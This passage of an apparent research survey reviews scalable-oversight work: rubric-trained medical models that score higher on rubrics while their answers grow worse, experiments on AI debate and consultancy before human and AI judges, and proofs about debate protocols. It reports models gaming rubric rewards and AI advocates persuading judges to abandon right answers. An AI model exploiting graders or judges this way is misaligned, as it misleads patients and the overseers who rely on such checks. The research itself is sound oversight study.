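The test is easy to adapt to contested questions because nobody has to know the best advice to use it. It only checks that an answer loses its credit for telling someone to call an ambulance once that instruction is removed.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A perfect grader would not have solved the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also had judges compare the original model with the trained one. Even when the model had been trained with the strong grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded including content and did not specify other failures,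 though their evidence is correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the reversal with physicians' criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on rubrics for medical questions and scored it on two sets of criteria from the HealthBench benchmark. Coverage is its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on the physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. For example, one criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

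Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The usual HealthBench score alone would have shown an improvement. Judges that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% of pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of these judges were AI models, so clinicians still need to confirm the result.

The model wrote about four times as much after training as before. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to 911.

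The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run this test on any rubric in an afternoon or so, before paying to train a model on it.

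### How far the remedies worked

The researchers found that shorter answers did not help, although length had seemed the obvious cause of the problem. The table shows the results of changing one thing at a time. Results varied by a few points between training runs, so small differences mean little.

| Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
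| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. Each group has a failure clause that cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

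Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score did at least as well, so the strict all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. Not rewarding each criterion separately seems to help. But even ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the loss. Points still add up across groups, and its answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

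Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the way rubrics add up points. The experiment with unchanged wording shows that the way points are added matters, but most of the loss remained after grouping, so missing criteria may well account for part of it.

A simpler approach did better on both medical measures. The researchers trained the model to imitate sample answers from the same collection of medical data, without using a reward. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score to 35.1. It did worse elsewhere, including a drop of 5.7 points on medical exam questions, and the approach requires somebody to supply good answers to imitate. Still, the results suggest that a rubric may be safer for testing a model than for training it.

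Fan and Yoon address this by making the grader look for evidence. The grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that never asks where the patient lives gets no credit for that criterion. Their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, raised scores on HealthBench Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points compared with other methods. On PubMedQA, a test with known answers, it raised scores by 6 to 20 points compared with training with an ordinary grader. Because they changed several things at once, it is hard to tell how much the new scoring rule contributed.

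Other researchers have tried to improve the criteria. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model grouped the proposals by meaning and kept a criterion only if all three had suggested it. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, rated the resulting rubrics as more clinically relevant than those from a single model.

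A small Qwen model scored 6.3 on HealthBench Hard before training. It scored between 23.6 and 26.0 after training on rubrics from a single model, and 32.7 after training on consensus rubrics. Subtracting points for wrong statements, instead of treating them like omissions, raised the score to 36.4, and adding a method for breaking ties between answers raised it to 39.0. But training on consensus rubrics alone cut the model's score on a test of following instructions from 87 to 45, and the full method restored it only to 75.

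These scores are weaker evidence of medical competence than they appear. On HealthBench Hard, the finished model beat all three models that wrote its criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 10.6. Yet on MedMCQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions, the finished model got 59% right, while those three models got between 80% and 84%. It had probably learned much more about what a HealthBench answer should look like than about medicine.

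### Whose judgment a rubric records

Zhu and colleagues' consensus is between three language models. The models may have been trained on much of the same text, so they could agree on common but outdated advice. The filter also discards any criterion that only one or two of them proposed. It will usually keep a reminder that most answers need, but it may drop a criterion about an interaction with one of the patient's less common medicines. The experts' ratings could still improve, because removing many weak criteria raises the list's average relevance even if a vital one is lost too.

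Keeping only the criteria that a majority of physicians support has a different weakness. It makes the rubric more reliable, but it can remove the criteria that address the patient's question. Suppose three physicians write criteria for advice to the 75-year-old woman. One requires the answer to recommend a statin, another requires it to advise against starting one at her age, and the third requires it to leave the choice to her. None of these criteria has a majority, so all three are removed. The physicians all agree that the answer should mention the lower risk of a heart attack and the possible side effects, so those two criteria remain. An answer could then get full marks while giving her any of the three recommendations.

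Without a filter, the rubric records the view of whoever wrote it. If the first physician wrote the criterion and gave it 10 points, an answer that leaves the choice to the patient loses those points, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a medical error. Training on that rubric would teach a model to recommend statins to everyone like her. HealthBench's physicians come from 60 countries, so a writer's view may also reflect local guidelines that don't apply to the patient.

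Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's judgment, so that a reader can tell whether a model made a mistake or agreed with a minority. A developer could go further and write a separate rubric for each of the three positions in the statin dispute, then report all three scores. An answer that scored well on one rubric and badly on the others would be taking a side, and the woman could be told which side.

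In 94% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, only two physicians graded the answer, so a split has no majority or minority. Identifying one would take many more physicians. A split may also reflect inconsistent grading rather than a difference of opinion. In an earlier study that they cite, pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice, and for one borderline diagnosis they agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the splits would disappear if the same two physicians graded the answer again.

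## AI debate before judges with strong prior beliefs

A patient who asks an AI system about statins has to decide whether to believe the answer based on the reasons given for it, with no panel of physicians to grade it. Researchers have tested how well a single justification helps people in this position judge an answer, and whether they judge better when a second AI system argues the other side.

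### Whether one justification helps a reader

Measuring how often people judge an answer correctly after reading its justification can hide their failure to notice errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything it says will also be right 90% of the time, without ever noticing an error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a score that avoids this problem. It sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether a reader judged it correctly before seeing the justification. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share that readers judge correctly once they have the justification. A reader who accepts everything gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

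In a small study by the same researchers, 19 university students each judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without a justification and eight others with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it may well be chance. The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part, so they could probably work out many of the answers themselves. Justifications did help small AI models that had to judge without first reasoning, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. A justification seems to help most when the reader could not have checked the answer alone.

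More accurate models were often harder to check. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B got 77.9% of the questions right and DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9%. AI models acted as readers. Of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, they caught 59.5% of Llama's but only 7.3% of DeepSeek's when shown the justification. The DeepSeek figure is rough because the model made only about eight mistakes in 200 questions. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on the competition problems, where it was far more accurate than the small models and also the easiest to check. But on all five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to check.

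Training may be part of the reason. When developers trained a small model called Tulu on preferences between pairs of answers, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose, but the share of initially accepted errors that readers caught fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

### Adding an opponent

A reader who can't find the flaw in an AI's justification might find it with help from a second AI that is looking for it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Theorists have since proved versions of this claim under strict assumptions, but only experiments can show whether it holds for people reading ordinary arguments.

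Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge hears no opponent. The assigned answer is right half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this can make consultancy look worse than it should, because the consultant must often defend an answer it would not have given. The patient's chatbot presumably recommends the answer it rates best, so consultancy experiments probably overstate how often a single adviser would mislead her.

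In the first tests, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the studies that followed. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same material as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

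Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, rather than from better checking. This matters for contested questions because the judge often already has the evidence. For example, an arbitrator deciding whether a text message is a written order can read both the contract and the message.

### Sixty-eight judges and 121 claims about COVID-19

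Unlike these experiments, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) looked at what judges believed beforehand. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that fact-checkers had labelled true or false using scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Holding a mainstream view of the pandemic isn't enough to judge a claim like this, since someone who trusts masks may think cloth ones work just as well. Before discussion, judges with mainstream views were right only about 64% of the time, and sceptics were right almost as often.

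In each session, the judge marked a claim as true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and answered again after three rounds of argument. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in consultancy one copy argued for its assigned answer. Judges could question the advocates in both formats. The advocates could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not open them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

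| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. The result for sceptics was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

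Debate raised sceptics' accuracy by seven points, as much as it raised that of the mainstream judges. Its advantage over consultancy was smaller among sceptics because consultancy also raised their accuracy. This difference in advantage between the two groups may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Consultants were persuasive whether they were right or wrong. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 74.7% of the 83 sessions where the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in about half of the 140 sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one. In a debate, one of the debaters defends the right answer. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions, so a good part of debate's advantage came from keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds.

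Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser, but less so after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

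The way judges were assigned weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more practised as a result, and probably more careful. They started out only slightly more accurate, but careful readers may also gain more from any set of arguments. The debate judges' rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% is therefore safer evidence than the 10-point advantage over consultancy. But the study had no group that simply thought again or read both sides' sources, so some of the rise might have happened without a debate.

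### Debate with human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by having each participant judge only one debate or consultancy. They analysed answers from 507 people in five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. For one topic, supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought people had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, either that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights or that it had only funded research and then lost interest. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief, which usually led them to the wrong statement. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments for both sides.

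Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). Nineteen of them moved to the right answer and four moved away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 moving to the right answer and 18 away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73. The groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people, but the changes of mind are clearer evidence for debate.

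The 45 people who began with the wrong general belief seemed to gain the most. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than a coin flip, and the gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = .163).

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, to test whether the debate had changed their broader belief. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the debated question beforehand. Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions, because this group was about as accurate as the people who answered the debated question. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so this remains uncertain.

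Taking a majority vote among judges helped more than having them discuss the debate. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose.

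The AI judges' results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table covers four of the judges. The first column of figures shows how they did with no instruction about what to believe. The second shows how they did when the researchers told them to answer as someone who held the wrong general belief, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the wrong belief |
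|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

When the judges were assigned no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models mostly knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate. The results for assigned beliefs are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to the wrong answer may only be following its instruction to play a role. The experiment therefore can't show whether a debate would correct an AI judge that actually believed the wrong answer.

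Elasky and colleagues describe more specifically when debate helps an AI judge. One model solves a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Nearly all the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

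Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition looks like a problem for contested questions. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through that input, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a text message isn't formal enough to be an order. Elasky and colleagues tested their method only in fields where a program can check the answer.

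### Reducing a dispute to a crux

Debaters have to keep defending their side even after their opponent has shown that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them change their minds. Two AI systems answer a question independently, and if they disagree, they exchange arguments until they agree, for up to five turns. At each turn, they look for the crux, which is the premise, inference or sub-question their disagreement depends on. Each system then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. After the discussion, a weaker model reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

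In the dispute over the extra drains, the crux might be whether the contract defines "writing" to include electronic messages. An arbitrator could check that by reading the contract, which is much easier than weighing two full arguments about text messages.

The researchers collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two systems had initially answered correctly. On average, the weak judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after a standard debate. The method did better in 10 of 12 combinations of systems, judges and question sets.

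The judges seem to have done very little checking. In the runs where the paper reports these figures, the two systems agreed in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the two systems. If the one that was right gave in, both ended up supporting the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge nearly always accepted that answer. Adopting the initial answer of the more accurate system in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, though a user might not know which system that was. Stronger judges, tested with one pair of systems, did slightly better with debate.

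Debate shows the judge the objection, but these judges were too weak to make much use of it. When the two systems collaborate instead, they make better use of what they know, but usually neither one raises objections for the judge to consider.

For contested questions, I worry more that the judge won't hear the objection. Two AI systems may agree that a text message is a written order even though competent lawyers are divided, and the arbitrator would then think the question was settled. A designer could ask the systems to identify the crux without trying to agree on it, so that the judge gets a simpler question and the arguments on each side. The experiment hardly tested this, since only 12 of the 619 discussions ended with a disagreement for the judge to resolve.

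### Disputes without an answer key

All these studies scored judges against known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that people have the strongest beliefs about politically divisive topics, which often have no ground truth. On those topics, researchers could measure whether a debate changed people's minds, but not whether it improved their judgment. Even the COVID-19 study, where judges had strong beliefs about a divisive subject, used claims that scientists could test.

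Suppose 100 judges are asked whether a hospital should dismiss nurses who refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. Before a debate, 40 say yes, and afterwards 55 do. The judges who changed their minds may have understood the problem better, or the side in favour may have had the better advocate.

The results on factual claims can carry over only if something makes a verdict right or wrong. On Dworkin's view, one answer could be right because it has the better justification. Someone who doubts that could use a substitute for the right answer, such as the answer people would give if they knew all the relevant facts and had heard the best arguments on each side. But researchers would have to agree on the substitute before they could say that a debate had brought anyone closer to it.

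For debate to work, the better position would also have to be easier to defend. In a debate about masks, the advocate for the false claim must misread a study or cite a bad one, and the opponent can point this out. In the debate about the nurses, neither advocate has to say anything false. One can argue that a patient's safety outweighs a nurse's freedom to refuse, and the other that nobody should lose a job over a medical decision about their own body. If debate works because lies are hard to defend, that would not help a judge choose between these two arguments.

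Judges would also have to respond to the strength of the case rather than the skill of the advocate. AI judges did not do this reliably in appeals on which human judges had split. People can't assume that they do it either, since a single consultant in the COVID-19 study could persuade about half the judges to abandon a right answer.

Researchers could at least test debate on questions that are still open. For example, they could have held debates about statins for people over 75 before the STAREE trial's results came out, recorded the judges' verdicts, and later scored them against the results. The debaters could not have looked up the answer, and some of the judges would have had strong views. The test would still use a question of fact, but one closer to a contested question than a claim that fact-checkers had already labelled.

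A debate on a question of value can also be useful without showing which side is right. The dispute about the nurses depends partly on facts, such as how much vaccinating staff reduces infections among patients and how many nurses would leave. Researchers could ask the judges about these facts before and after the debate and score their answers against the best evidence. If the 15 people who changed sides had also corrected a mistake about infections, the debate probably gave them a good reason to change. If their factual beliefs stayed the same, they may have heard a consideration that was new to them, or a fluent speaker may have won them over. Repeating the debate with the two AI systems' sides swapped would help to distinguish these explanations, because a fluent system should win people over whichever side it argues.

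If the two camps now agree about infections and staffing but still divide 55 to 45, more evidence about the vaccine is unlikely to bring them together. They disagree about how much risk to patients would justify dismissing a nurse, which the hospital will have to decide even though no fact can settle it.

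## Mathematical guarantees for limited human checkers

Experiments on debate show how well judges did with the questions and AI systems that researchers chose. They can't rule out that a system better at deception would fool the same judges. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to prove a limit on how often a person will accept a false claim, however the system argues for it.

These guarantees build on the interactive proof, introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that a liar would probably get wrong. Suppose a woman says she can taste the difference between two colas that taste identical to her friend. The friend tosses a coin to choose a cola, pours it out of her sight and asks which one it is. Someone guessing would get ten cups right only about once in 1,024 attempts, so ten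 right answers give the friend strong evidence for a difference he still can't taste.

Soundness is a limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Here the limit is 1 in 1,024. Completeness is a minimum chance that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover defends it honestly. A woman who can tell the colas apart will always pass, as long as her friend doesn't mix up the cups.

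### When the verifier is a person

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who does make mistakes and has time for only a limited number of questions. The prover is a language model defending a fixed claim. The person asks a question and checks the answer. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each check that passes raises an evidence score, and the person accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold. The person also rejects the claim if time runs out first, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false.

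The score starts at 1 and the threshold is 1/δ, where δ is the largest chance of accepting a false claim that the person will tolerate. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. To know how much a passed check is worth, the person needs two numbers:

- q, the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly
- c, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

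Together they give q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q), a limit on how often a false claim passes the check when a fallible person performs it. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄.

The first theorem is that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation. When the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises. The bound then follows by the same reasoning that shows a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds will reach $20 at most one time in 20.

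The second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the person accepts a true claim. The bound is the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model supplies what the check needs and the chance that the person performs the check correctly. This theorem requires an honest model and enough rounds to reach the threshold, neither of which the first theorem requires.

### Twenty requirements and one fault

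Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. An organizer picks a requirement at random, checks it, and picks again from all 20. Each check has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The chance that every check has missed it is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59 (0.95⁵⁹). The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1/0.95 after each error-free check, so after 59 such checks it is 20.6, the reciprocal of 0.95⁵⁹.

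Now suppose the organizer wrongly fails a sound item 1% of the time. A faultless schedule would then pass all 59 checks only 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). The organizer could recheck any item that fails. If mistakes on the two checks were independent, a faultless schedule would pass 99.4% of the time, but the same person may well misread a confusing record twice.

With a list this short, the organizer would do better to check every requirement once. This always finds the fault if the organizer never passes a broken item, and the organizer accepts a faultless schedule 82% of the time. A longer list makes random checks even weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the schedule has 100 requirements and the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly. Reaching the threshold then takes 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if the organizer spends four out of five questions following up on the conversation.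 An organizer with time for only 20 checks would therefore reject every schedule, including faultless ones.

Random checks are powerful when a single fault shows up in many of them. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The verifier picks a random string of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn, and compares the result with the same string multiplied by the claimed product. If even one number in the product is wrong, the results differ for at least half of all possible strings. Five such checks leave at most about a 3% chance of missing the error, however large the matrices are. This guarantee comes from the algebra of matrices, and nobody knows of a comparable random check for legal opinions.

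### What the user has to supply

The theorems take q and c as given. In the schedule example, q comes from counting the requirements, but c is harder to justify. It has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model's answers are accurate but easy to misread, so an average success rate across many reviewers wouldn't be enough. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably.

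In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers, using whatever questions it liked. On a set of hard science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. None of Haiku's questions had a known chance of exposing an error, so the theorems don't apply to these conversations. The results do show how little cross-examination may help when the questioner can't check the answers.

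Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover only statements that are definitely true or false, so better checks would not extend them to contested judgments. Soundness limits the chance of accepting a false claim, so it guarantees nothing about "the hospital should dismiss the nurses" if that statement is neither true nor false. A reviewer could still use the method on factual parts of the argument, such as whether every cited study reports the findings attributed to it.

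### Two provers instead of one

With a single prover, a verifier can check very long computations if someone can write down every step mathematically. Nobody can do that for a question like "is this clause ambiguous?", which takes human judgment. Theorists therefore treat the human as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results don't carry over to computations that consult an oracle. Adding a second prover who argues against the first restores much of the power of those results.

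*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Neither system has to defend a false claim, and both may give the same answer.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when the true figure is 78,498. Bob asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks that half and asks again. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With some addition and one easy test, the judge has caught an error in a count that would have taken far longer to repeat. Irving and colleagues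 prove that ideal debaters could use this approach to settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take astronomically long.

Bob could pick the right half only because he knew the true counts. In the proof, both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can both use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her 100 statements is false. But finding out which one means finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time, so Bob has to guess. If he picks a range without a factor, he loses the debate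 even though he was right that the number is not prime.

Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in early experiments on debate. Similarly, a lawyer might read a 300-page opinion and be sure that its conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it contradicts a settled rule, but be unable to find the faulty step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But this only works if Alice can produce a complete argument that a person could check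 step by step. Both debaters also have to be good at predicting how a human would judge each step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false one. In the example of the large number, he can say that each of the 100 ranges is 99% likely to contain no factor and that the claim as a whole is false. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach a question that the judge can answer. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she finds in Bob's estimates, so she can't earn much here, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

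The drawback of this protection is that Bob could also give low estimates to the parts of a good argument. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small doubts about its parts can't overturn, a condition called stability. An argument is stable with a value of ρ (rho) if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument with 20 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 20. If a claim rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds of the studies support it, ρ is only 4.

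Alice must also know the answer to every part of her argument, and Bob needs somewhat more computing power than she has. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. If an honest Alice has no stable argument, she loses because the protocol can't distinguish her from a liar. The original paper contained a mistake in the definition of stability that invalidated the main theorem, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

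### The best possible debate

The newest protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), handles the same kinds of argument and gives a guarantee for each question. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses immediately, or continue the debate on one part, which he picks at random with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

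Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, and that a majority would be enough. If a majority doesn't support it, at most 49 papers do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she is wrong about, and have about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single error would reverse the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he would object that the argument is too sensitive.

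The chance of catching a false claim shrinks with each level of argument. If every part splits again in the same way, for three levels in total, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 191 times raises that chance to at least 95% and requires 191 human judgments. Judging every part at the lowest level would require 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

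Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human questions and see the answers. For the schedule with 20 requirements, their formula implies that being right 95% of the time about both good and bad schedules requires at least 18 checks, so checking all 20 is close to the best possible.

An argument may not need a second debater if it is stable, meaning that a few wrong human answers can't change the result. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is then enough, because the verifier can check a small random sample. They see this as a way to avoid debate's assumptions that the two AI systems are equally able and that one is truthful, which may not hold in practice. Earlier work has shown that no such shortcut exists in general when the result depends on every answer.

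### The judge as the standard

In the schedule example, the records determine whether the claim is true, and the organizer may misread them. The debate theorems instead define the correct answer as the one reached by following a specified procedure and asking a human whenever it calls for judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a contract, where "correctness is defined by human judgement". Under this definition, a human judgment can't be mistaken, because there is nothing else for it to match.

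The theorems can therefore apply to contested questions, which Zhang and colleagues had to exclude, but they guarantee only the answer that each judge would have reached by going through the whole procedure with unlimited patience. For the site manager's text message about the extra drains, the procedure might ask a judge whether the contract defines "writing", whether builders normally treat texts as orders, and whether the two companies had relied on texts before, and then go with the majority of the answers. One judge might answer yes to two of these questions and another to only one. A perfect debate before the first judge would then conclude that the text was a written order, while a perfect debate before the second would conclude that it wasn't, and both results would satisfy the theorems.

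That may still be worth having, because an arbitrator can't read everything, and it would be useful to know what they would have decided if they had. But if the question has a right answer, as Dworkin would expect, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the arbitrator would reach it, even after reading everything.

The procedure matters as much as the judge. Someone has to decide which questions to ask, whether to hear counterarguments and how to combine the answers, and a different choice could reverse the verdict even with the same judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving, states explicitly that the theory assumes the procedure gives safe results when run on real people's judgments. The debate protocol only makes it easier to find out what those results would be.

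### Judges who disagree

Judges don't all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgment as random. Suppose a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study because of a flaw in the study's methods. It must state what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three-quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if about three-quarters of them agree. This rewards the model for describing the disagreement accurately.

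The paper's formula requires about 20 million rater judgments on the disputed step, even in a favourable case where a small change in opinion moves the final result by no more than the same amount. This is because the protocol still has to test the stated share to within a sixth of a percentage point. The number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is the point of the theorem. A practical version would use a rougher test.

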